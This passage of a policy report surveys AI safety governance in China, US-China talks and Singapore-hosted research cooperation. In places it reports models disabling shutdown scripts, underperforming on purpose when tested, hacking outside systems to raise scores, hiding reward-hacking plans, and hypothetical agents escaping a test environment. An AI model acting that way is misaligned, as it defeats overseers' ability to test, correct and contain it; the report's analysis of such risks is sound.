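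No G7 or EU country is a member of WAICO. Seven of the eleven BRICS countries signed, but India, which held its own AI summit and also wants to speak for poorer countries, did not. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led coalition meant to keep AI and chip supply chains secure from China. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining the Chinese system could lose their place in the American one.

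China was the first member to ratify the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a foreign ministry spokesman said on 9 November, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). He said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South. Russia has also accepted the agreement. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as both the day the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian decree accepting it, so one of the dates may be wrong.

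Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes the members' first summit in Beijing, where an Iranian official complained about "unilateral coercive measures", the phrase China had used in 2023. Iran is under heavy sanctions and has its own reasons to want a forum where that complaint is welcome. So far, the organisation looks more like a development agency than a safety institute. It might agree on useful standards, but the rules Sytnik describes give it no power to test a frontier model or stop a release.

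President Xi Jinping opened the 2026 conference. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) summarises his speech as four observations, one of which was that countries should be more aware of risks and keep AI "secure and controllable". His specific promises, none of which concerned testing models, were 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, centres for applying AI with six regional groups, and a weather warning system for 30 countries.

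### Talks with Washington

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Under Trump, the two countries' leaders took up the subject themselves, and they met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

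The September summit in Washington added a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Americans called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

An incident channel is a modest measure but could be valuable. If agents belonging to Orrin, the invented developer from the earlier examples, left a test environment and entered the computers of a Chinese port, Chinese officials would see an attack from an American address and might assume the American government had ordered it. A quick message explaining that the agents had escaped and how to shut them out could prevent retaliation. The channel would not prevent the escape, and it would depend on Orrin telling its own government promptly, which some real companies failed to do in 2026.

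Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The 2023 Initiative used almost the same words, but it addressed developers, whereas Xi was addressing governments.

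The next day, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the clearest result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. This goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

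Bessent's description varied within the interview. He referred first to any military decision, then to "major military actions", and finally to major operations that nobody should launch without human involvement. Involvement is also weaker than control, since an officer who has thirty seconds to approve a program's list of targets is involved but hardly in control. Without a joint text or a way to check compliance, each army can decide for itself what the promise covers.

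There is little reporting of anything broader. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but neither the Global Times account nor Bessent's remarks mention any. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account also promised greater cooperation on AI, while the American government had not yet published its own account. That day Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

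Both presidents endorse human control, but their agreement on it covers only military decisions, not loss of control over a company's model.

### The slowdown and the Call for Control

China has been no more willing than the United States to slow frontier development. In the 2025 Action Plan, its government called on countries to build digital infrastructure faster and encouraged "bold experimentation". In July 2026, the state planning agency and other departments published a plan promising more data, better access to computing power and more open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The government would probably not have published these plans if it intended to accept a pause.

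The two governments have opposite reasons for opposing a pause. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and he thought China was probably many years behind in chips. If he is even roughly right, a pause would keep China in second place. Chinese officials would also have to trust that American companies had stopped. Both sides might more readily accept a slowdown they could verify, but neither government has proposed one.

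China was also not among the 22 countries whose leaders backed the Call for Control at its launch in September. Much of the text was consistent with China's position three years earlier, when it asked for risk-based testing and an international institution. But the Call asks for mandatory testing before release. This would particularly burden Chinese companies, because they publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. China had also said that it wanted the institution to be within the United Nations, and the Call came from two European governments.

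### Concern, leadership or self-defence

China's statements could reflect its leaders' sincere worry, a desire to lead where the United States has withdrawn, or an effort to protect Chinese industry from limits. A government could easily have all three motives.

The best evidence that China's concern is sincere is that its language on human control has changed little. Xi repeated it in 2026, after American officials and most summit texts had dropped the subject. China had also accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley. The military understanding would restrict China's own army, if China keeps to it. But repeating a phrase commits China to nothing, and the 2025 plan omitted it.

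The case that China is bidding for leadership rests on its timing and what it has built. It proposed WAICO six months after Trump returned to office, put the headquarters in Shanghai and sent its president to open the 2026 conference. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists, describes that conference as a crucial venue for Beijing to pitch a different model of global AI development. The American withdrawal gave China an opening, but China already had the ambition in 2023, when it published its Initiative and the United States was leading on AI safety.

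China's defence of its industry is the most consistent theme. After the American government accused China in April 2026 over the intellectual property of AI laboratories, a Chinese spokesman called the claims "utterly groundless" and told Washington to stop its "technological coercion" (CGTN, *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson*, 2026). Open source, fewer technology barriers and training for foreign officials would all help Chinese companies find customers abroad. This commercial interest explains China's refusal to slow down better than it explains Xi's decision to raise human control at a meeting where chips were the more urgent dispute.

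For now, leadership and industry explain more of what China has spent money and effort on, and concern explains mainly what its leaders say. Future behaviour could separate the motives better:

- **The incident channel.** If China used it to report a dangerous failure by a Chinese model before outsiders discovered it, that would be strong evidence of concern, because the report would embarrass a Chinese company.
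- **Other countries' texts.** A government that mainly wants to lead will prefer its own forum even when another has similar aims. If China joined the Call for Control, the leadership explanation would look weaker. Its ambassador's invitation to the United States to join WAICO, which UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports, says less, since China would gain from either answer.
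- **Chip controls.** If safety talks are mainly a bargaining tool, China should suspend them when Washington tightens controls and lose interest if Washington lifts them.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. Three days later Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI safety, which counts slightly against the bargaining explanation. But Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing needed Trump's goodwill to stop further controls, which would have given Xi a reason to be agreeable whatever he thought about AI risk. Better evidence of real concern about AI risk would be a case in which Chinese regulators held back a powerful Chinese model at home because it was dangerous, without trying to influence a foreign government.

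## China's domestic rules and its AI development drive

The Chinese government can impose rules on AI companies within months, and no court or opposition party is likely to stop it. Its domestic rules are therefore better evidence of its priorities than its speeches. China has regulated public AI services since 2023, earlier than most governments, but the binding rules mainly control what chatbots produce and how they treat their users. Officials have described the risk of losing control of AI in more detail each year, but almost entirely in non-binding documents.

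### What the state promotes

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The policy aims for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), a newsletter from a Washington think tank. It is unclear whether these are percentages of people, firms or devices, but the targets give local officials a reason to show results quickly. The policy sets no comparable target for safety, and its short passage on risk mentions opaque models, invented answers and discrimination, none of which is a frontier risk.

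China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", as War on the Rocks (2026) quotes it. In May 2024 the finance ministry, state banks and other public investors set up the third phase of a national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion. A national fund for AI companies followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. Both funds buy stakes in companies to earn a return, rather than giving grants. Several cities also give start-ups vouchers for computing time.

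American export controls limit what this money can buy. Chinese laboratories still want more high-end chips but have reorganised around the shortage, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of that year's World AI Conference. One drawback is the time engineers spend adapting models to Chinese chips.

### What companies must do

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers a chatbot or image generator to the public in mainland China. Providers must, among other things, keep their services from producing content that undermines the state. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It had registered 302 generative AI services by the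 end of 2024. Developers who do not serve the public are exempt, so the measures do not cover models still in the laboratory.

A national standard, in force since November 2025, explains how to run the assessment. 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, states that at least 96% of a company's training data must count as safe and that its chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions likely to draw an unwanted answer. Unsafe material includes calls to subvert state power, violence, discrimination and the illegal use of people's images. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are both subject to the standard, helped to write it.

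The standard is formally only a recommendation. But Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* points out that the laboratories depend on the CAC for permission to operate their models in China. A company that ignored the standard would therefore struggle to register.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video with a mark that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. A separate regulation on AI companions took effect in July 2026. Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore that follows Chinese safety policy, reports in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) that officials softened the draft overall but strengthened its protections for children.

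China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes a new article in which the state promises to support AI research, data and computing, and to strengthen risk monitoring. The article creates no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

Suppose a hypothetical Chinese developer has built a chatbot that can also break into company networks. Before launch, the rules require the developer to check its training data, test the chatbot's refusals, register the service and add labels, but not to measure how well the model can hack. Some of the test questions might ask for help with a cyberattack, but a refusal shows only that the model declines when asked directly, and users often find ways around that. If the developer published the model's weights without running a public service in China, it would probably not have to register.

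The emphasis on content reflects the state's greatest fear, a threat to political security. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk that began with political security. He warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest, SCSP reports. *Digital Rights Report July 2026*, by the campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC), cites research on China's technical standards for generative AI, which treat content that departs from the Communist Party's narratives as a security risk. A Chinese company can therefore pass an official safety test that has almost nothing to do with frontier risk.

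### Frontier risk in official advice

Officials deal with frontier risk mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes under the CAC's guidance. Three editions have appeared, each in September. In 2024 the drafters said they could not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

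The 2025 edition added a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence as the step before such a bid for control. It also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the regulator's website said was meant to guard against threats to human survival. TC260 wrote the edition in the same year that the United States removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute.

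The third edition of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, says this edition added loss of control, but the framework already included the idea in 2024. The newer material in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) draws on reported incidents in which models disabled a shutdown script, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework also calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself. On the day the framework came out, the state-owned newspaper China Daily dismissed American calls to slow such development as "self-serving", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

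Much of the framework is about other things. The drafters call AI innovation the "first priority", and the safety risks they list include bias, data leaks, robots that hurt people, and foreign export controls on chips and software. They also admit that people can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. The government still encourages open release. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to the consultancy Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

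| Measure | In force | Legal status | Addresses frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Binding | No |
| Labelling rules | September 2025 | Binding | No |
| Security standard for generative AI | November 2025 | Recommended, but in practice needed to register | Hardly |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Law, but places no duty on companies | In general terms only |
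| Guidelines on AI agents | Issued May 2026 | Government policy | Partly |
| Rules on AI companions | July 2026 | Binding | No |
| Governance Framework | 2024, revised 2025 and 2026 | Advice | Yes |
| Safety standard for AI agents | Still in draft | Mandatory once adopted | Probably |

China has no compute threshold like the European or Korean one, and no other legal category for the most capable models.

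### New demands in 2026

In May 2026 the CAC, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, issued a policy on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the policy, developers must get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, asked for particular vigilance over frontier models that get past test environments and attack real systems.

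Lee and Hedlin summarise the regulator's recent demands as controls on behaviour, traceable models, safety testing, and protection against system weaknesses and loss of control. These are the right subjects, but officials have not published the level of ability that makes testing compulsory or the test result that would stop a release. Outside assessments are optional for developers.

The policy on agents is also in tension with the AI Plus targets. If agents spread as fast as the State Council wants, most will be in use by 2027, perhaps before the mandatory standard exists.

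Some of the clearest criticism comes from inside the system. Hu Naying works on safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank whose researchers have reproduced some of the 2026 incidents. In an article of 28 October, *AI越界警示* (Hu, 2026), she wrote that some frontier models had exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain test conditions. She also said that telling a model not to use the internet was no substitute for disconnecting it. She argued that China still needs better methods for evaluating dangerous autonomy, overseeing tests during development and monitoring models after release, and called for stronger independent testing of highly autonomous models before release.

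Other official projects reflect the older priorities. In July Chinese authorities began to build a safety benchmark for AI models. It targets risks including data leaks and invented answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). In the autumn officials announced plans for a broader law covering the whole life cycle of AI, Thorbecke reports, but they have not published a draft.

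Lee and Hedlin go further, claiming that the government has sent CAC and NDRC officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. If so, China has come close to official control of frontier releases. No other outlet appears to have confirmed the visits. The nearest match is a July Reuters report based on unnamed sources, carried in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). It describes meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, led by the commerce ministry and attended by the NDRC, about whether to restrict foreign access to China's best models and how to punish the theft of AI technology. Lee and Hedlin may be describing those meetings loosely, or there may have been others that reporters missed. The part of their claim with some confirmation concerns foreign access to the models,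 not their safety.

Later events support that reading. In October the commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Language models that officials judge "world-leading" could also face limits on deployment abroad. Such a ban would make foreigners a little safer if it worked, but it follows the logic of guarding a strategic asset, since a Chinese company could still use the same model at home.

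### What Chinese developers publish

The American research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety tests of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found safety results specific to the model for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those results were available by the time of launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

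This count is too harsh because it treats small variants the same as main models. Nine companies cannot have released 857 separate flagships in under six years, so the total must include many such variants. A company that tested its main model thoroughly and then released nine smaller versions untested would score 10%. The count is also too generous as a measure of frontier safety testing, because SemiAnalysis included any specific result, including tests for rude output or privacy. The firm found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public test results for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. It did not produce an equivalent figure for American companies, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

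Companies may test more than they publish. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but did not release the results. It also records that 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and that five more signed an updated version in July 2025. These commitments have not led to much publishing. SCSP suggests this is partly because politically sensitive content threatens a developer's business sooner than a catastrophe that may never happen. If the laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority, as the Asia Society's researchers found, they will do little about dangers that no rule covers.

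Chinese AI companies' safety practices changed noticeably in the autumn of 2026. In November Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke describes as a first for a major Chinese company. DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages after security reviews. It has also worked with Concordia AI on a scheme that sorts models by danger. Under the scheme, Z.ai would publish a "green" model in full, hold back the weights of a "yellow" one while it studied them, and suspend a "red" one until it had completed a review.

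Tencent and Moonshot also reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models, and Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest flagship model. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the proposed export ban. Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive, since customers who cannot download a model have to pay to use it. But the danger had also become harder to dismiss. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told an audience in Hong Kong that models would soon reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm".

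In July, Concordia AI updated its platform for monitoring frontier risk and reported in *AI Safety in China* that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to loss of control.

### The safety association

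The China AI Safety and Development Association is the country's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Its members presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Its Chinese name puts development before safety and more accurately calls it a "research network".

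The association gives foreign scientists and officials someone to talk to, and in July 2025 it convened the session at which companies updated their safety commitments. It cannot require a company to hand over a model and has no mandate to judge frontier risk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists it as one of many organisations interested in the subject, alongside five ministries, the internet regulator, the planning agency and the army. Lee and Hedlin write that much of China's technical expertise sits in research institutes that cannot demand access to the best models or see a company's internal records. Some government agencies lack the skills to do the testing themselves.

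This may be changing through the standards system. A new group on AI safety standards met for the first time on 31 March 2026 under Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its vice-chairs come from bodies that include the national cyber emergency centre and a research institute of the police ministry (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks. Standards matter more in China than in most countries because regulators turn them into conditions for doing business. This group could therefore become more influential than the association.

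### The gap between words and practice

China has called internationally for risk-based testing and for AI that stays under human control. At home, it requires content testing and has included human control in guidance and in one policy on agents. A report from the internet conference of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) warned of danger to "even human survival" (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*), but the CAC's binding rules do not require anyone to check for that danger.

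The government could argue that its companies were behind. Until DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, few people thought that Chinese models were at the frontier, and a requirement to test for extreme abilities would have found little. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Beijing promotes growth when it feels technologically weak and reasserts control when it feels strong. By 2025 it felt strong in AI but its economy was weak, so the pattern no longer gave a clear prediction. The agent policy, the draft export ban and the planned law suggest that Beijing moved toward tighter control in 2026. It was drafting a mandatory standard while Washington was still refusing binding rules.

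Still, the CAC wrote detailed rules for chatbots within nine months of ChatGPT's release and finalized rules for AI companions within four months of publishing a draft. Two years after the CAC's own committee first described AI competing with humans for control, there is still no binding rule on this danger, more because of priorities than difficulty.

Britain has a similar gap between Burnham's warnings about human control and its laws, since Labour has not delivered the binding rules it promised in 2024. On law alone, Britain looks worse than China, which never promised its public a frontier law. But China has nothing comparable to the British institute, which tests the newest models and publishes its findings. The United States has a narrower gap, mainly because its leaders promise less. Bills that would make companies report safety incidents have stalled in Congress, according to Lee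 and Hedlin.

If Qinglan's hacking model were about to go on sale in both Britain and China, British testers might discover what it could do but could not stop the launch. Chinese officials could stop it by refusing to register the service. But under the current rules they would be checking whether the chatbot gave acceptable answers about politics, and they might never learn that it could break into a network.

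## Singapore and smaller states as hosts of safety cooperation

In April 2025, less than three months after the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, researchers from American and Chinese institutions met in Singapore and agreed on common priorities for AI safety research. Singapore has about six million people and no frontier developer. Small states have little power over the companies that build frontier models, so some have tried to bring together people with more influence over them.

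### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, from several governments' safety institutes, and from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Most of those present were scientists, and they contributed as individuals, so nothing they wrote bound their employers. A press account, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025), mentions "leaders from 11 countries", which makes the meeting sound like a summit.

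An eight-member committee prepared the draft. Three members worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua, two at the Mila institute in Montreal and one in Singapore. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, the British institute and NIST. They sent the draft to everyone attending and revised it over several rounds of comments, keeping the points on which researchers broadly agreed. This method tends to produce a long list because adding a colleague's subject is easier than removing one.

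The agenda has three areas. Suppose Orrin, the invented developer from the earlier examples, is building an agent to run a hospital's computer network.

*Assessing risk* means finding out how likely a system is to cause harm, and how severe the harm would be. Orrin could run an uplift study, in which one group of volunteers attempts a simulated attack on the hospital with the model's help and another attempts it without. If 20 of 50 succeed with the model and 4 of 50 without it, the model has made success five times as likely. The contributors also wanted better arrangements for outside auditors to test a model without getting a copy of it and without the company knowing exactly which tests they run.

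*Building trustworthy systems* covers stating what a system should do, designing it to do that, and checking the result. The first step is difficult. If Orrin rewards its agent for reporting few network failures, the agent may learn to stop reporting them. The contributors cite a real model that wrote "let's hack" and then passed its programming tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them.

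*Controlling systems after deployment* means monitoring them and intervening. Orrin might have a second program watch the agent and cut off its access if it disabled the hospital's logs. In 2025 this area also included society's readiness, such as whether the hospital could keep treating patients if the network went down.

### Why Americans and Chinese could both take part

The organisers limited the agenda to technical research and left out the policy questions most likely to divide the participants, such as whether governments should license models or restrict chip exports. They also looked for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that benefits everyone and gives a competitor little advantage. They compared this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share safety information. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor on the drafting committee, told Davies that companies could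 share their concerns without sharing "their secret sauce".

This works better for some kinds of research than for others. Song and colleagues thought a company might want to warn others that a new model could help criminals, but that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. Without those methods, though, other laboratories would find it hard to check the warning.

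Tegmark also said that the Paris summit had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He was probably right about researchers, but the split in Paris was between governments. American companies and universities were still willing to discuss safety with Chinese scientists in Singapore. No one from the federal government is on the list of contributors, and the only one from an American public body worked for New York City.

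### The second meeting

Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July, expresses more concern than the first consensus. In 2025 the contributors had written that current models were not capable enough to escape human control. A year later they called behaviour that undermines control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". One outside evaluator had found that a Claude model recognised tests so often that the results were not reliable evidence of its real behaviour.

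The contributors made society's readiness a fourth area because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also added a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles for managing them. Under one principle, least privilege, an agent gets only the access it needs for its task. Others require that people be able to trace an agent's actions to it and interrupt it. The contributors admitted that the evidence for the principles is uneven, and weakest for groups of agents working together.

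Chinese participation also widened. The 2025 list had Chinese universities and research institutes but none of the country's big technology companies, while the 2026 list includes staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. It also includes Hu Naying, the state think-tank researcher who later called for stronger independent testing of Chinese models before release. DeepSeek is on neither list. Again, no American federal agency took part.

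Clear limits on dangerous abilities were still a research priority in 2026, two years after ministers in Seoul had promised to propose thresholds.

### Singapore's reasons

At the New Delhi summit, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, explained Singapore's interest by comparing AI to aviation. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, she said, but could not run a thriving airport without caring how others build, maintain and direct aircraft (transcript in Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026). Singapore wants to use AI widely and will have to import most of it.

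Singapore brings in AI companies from both the United States and China. On 20 May 2026, the day after the second safety meeting, the government announced that OpenAI would commit more than S$300 million to Singapore, that Nvidia would open a research laboratory there, and that the Chinese robot makers Unitree and Slamtec would join local trials. These plans appear in *Singapore Deepens AI Ecosystem with Global Collaborators to Accelerate Real-World Deployment* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which also organises the safety meetings. That September, CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reported that Singapore was considering an invitation to join China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Singapore's regional bloc, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), had no common position on that body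 or on the American-led Pax Silica. Singapore therefore has good reason to prefer meetings that both powers can attend.

Singapore also prefers guidance and testing tools to binding law. It published a voluntary governance framework in 2019 and released AI Verify, a toolkit for testing systems against 11 ethical principles, in 2022, according to *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* in Issues in Science and Technology. In January 2026 it added a framework for AI agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), which it revised in May after comments from more than 60 companies, MLex reports. Singapore's approach began in 2019, so it cannot be a copy of American policy under Trump, though the two are similar.

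Teo argued for caution, saying that badly targeted rules could give citizens a "false promise" of protection. Her government does legislate when it has a clear aim, and in 2025 it required online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once notified. It may be moving towards legislation on AI safety too. AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) reported in September that she had raised the idea.

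Hosting also gives a small country standing. The Singapore government's latest strategy document, *NAIS update*, describes the country as "a credible partner on both AI innovation and governance". Tan Kiat How, a junior minister, compared AI with finance, saying Singapore became a financial centre despite its small home market because foreign firms could operate there with confidence (The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026)). Safety meetings partly advertise that confidence. This gives the host a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies it invites, though it doesn't make the meetings insincere.

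Singapore has also tried to represent its region. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by officials from IMDA, describes a challenge in which experts from Southeast Asia, China, India, Japan and South Korea tested advanced models in regional languages and against regional values.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

Small states have more formal weight at the United Nations, where each member has one vote in the General Assembly. In the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on technology policy, governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations on the compact. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details of the panel and dialogue, and the Assembly adopted the resulting resolution without a vote in August 2025.

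The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two of any nationality. They summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks each year, but may not prescribe policy. Governments, companies and others discuss that evidence at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. El Salvador and Estonia were the first co-chairs. Both the Panel and the Dialogue deal only with civilian AI.

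The United States let the resolution pass in 2025, but in February 2026 it and Paraguay cast the only votes against the panel's membership, which the Assembly approved 117 to 2. Washington was isolated on this question, but voting for the panel commits a government to very little, because the panel cannot tell anyone what to do. Frontier risk is also only one of the panel's subjects.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 27 September 2026 that countries should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. Such a treaty sets general aims and leaves most of the detail to later agreements, as the 1992 climate convention did. Balakrishnan also suggested an institution that could set technical standards and verify compliance, and he listed loss of control first among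 the risks. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. Afterwards, he told reporters that it was too early to say whether a convention was necessary.

### Switzerland, Kenya and Norway

Switzerland plans to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, continuing the series that began at Bletchley. The city already houses the UN's telecommunications agency, and Switzerland belongs to neither the EU nor the G7. Its own AI policy is moderate. In February 2025 the government chose to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, which concerns human rights and democracy, and to adapt existing Swiss laws instead of writing a general AI act. Hosts have largely set the subject of earlier summits, so the Swiss can decide whether frontier risk returns to the agenda. They will have competition from Britain, which hopes to conclude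 its Manchester Compact at the G20 in November 2027.

Kenya is the only African member of the institutes' network and joined without a safety institute of its own. Membership gives it methods and contacts. Its presence also helps the other members answer the complaint that a few rich countries are writing the rules of testing, although one member can hardly represent all of Africa.

Norway plans to follow up the Call for Control, which Singapore was at first the only Asian country to sign. In November Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, said the safety of the most advanced models would be his country's main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). At the same meeting, Nordic-Baltic ministers declared that the region relied too heavily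 on a few suppliers of critical digital services. Like Singapore, these countries are mainly customers, but most are also EU members, so they can press for enforcement of the AI Act as well as hold meetings.

### What has changed in laboratories and large states

There is no public record of a laboratory delaying a release or adding a test because of the Singapore Consensus. The organisers wanted investment in safety research to rise until it kept pace with spending on more capable models. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that spending on capabilities still outpaced safety efforts. They also wrote that better methods would not be enough "without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms", and that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. For example, a configuration error gave Anthropic's models internet access during the tests in which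 they broke into other systems. Least privilege, an old computer security rule, is meant to prevent such access, so another research agenda would not have helped much.

Teo found it "encouraging" that OpenAI had mentioned Singapore's safety institute in an article on safety standards, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. The mention shows that OpenAI had noticed the institute, but not that the company had changed its conduct.

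China is a more likely place for these meetings to have had influence. Concordia AI, which supplied one of the three lead writers of the 2026 document, also worked with Z.ai on its scheme for holding back dangerous models. People who meet foreign researchers in Singapore may well take ideas home. But the proposed export ban is a more likely reason for the caution Chinese companies showed that autumn.

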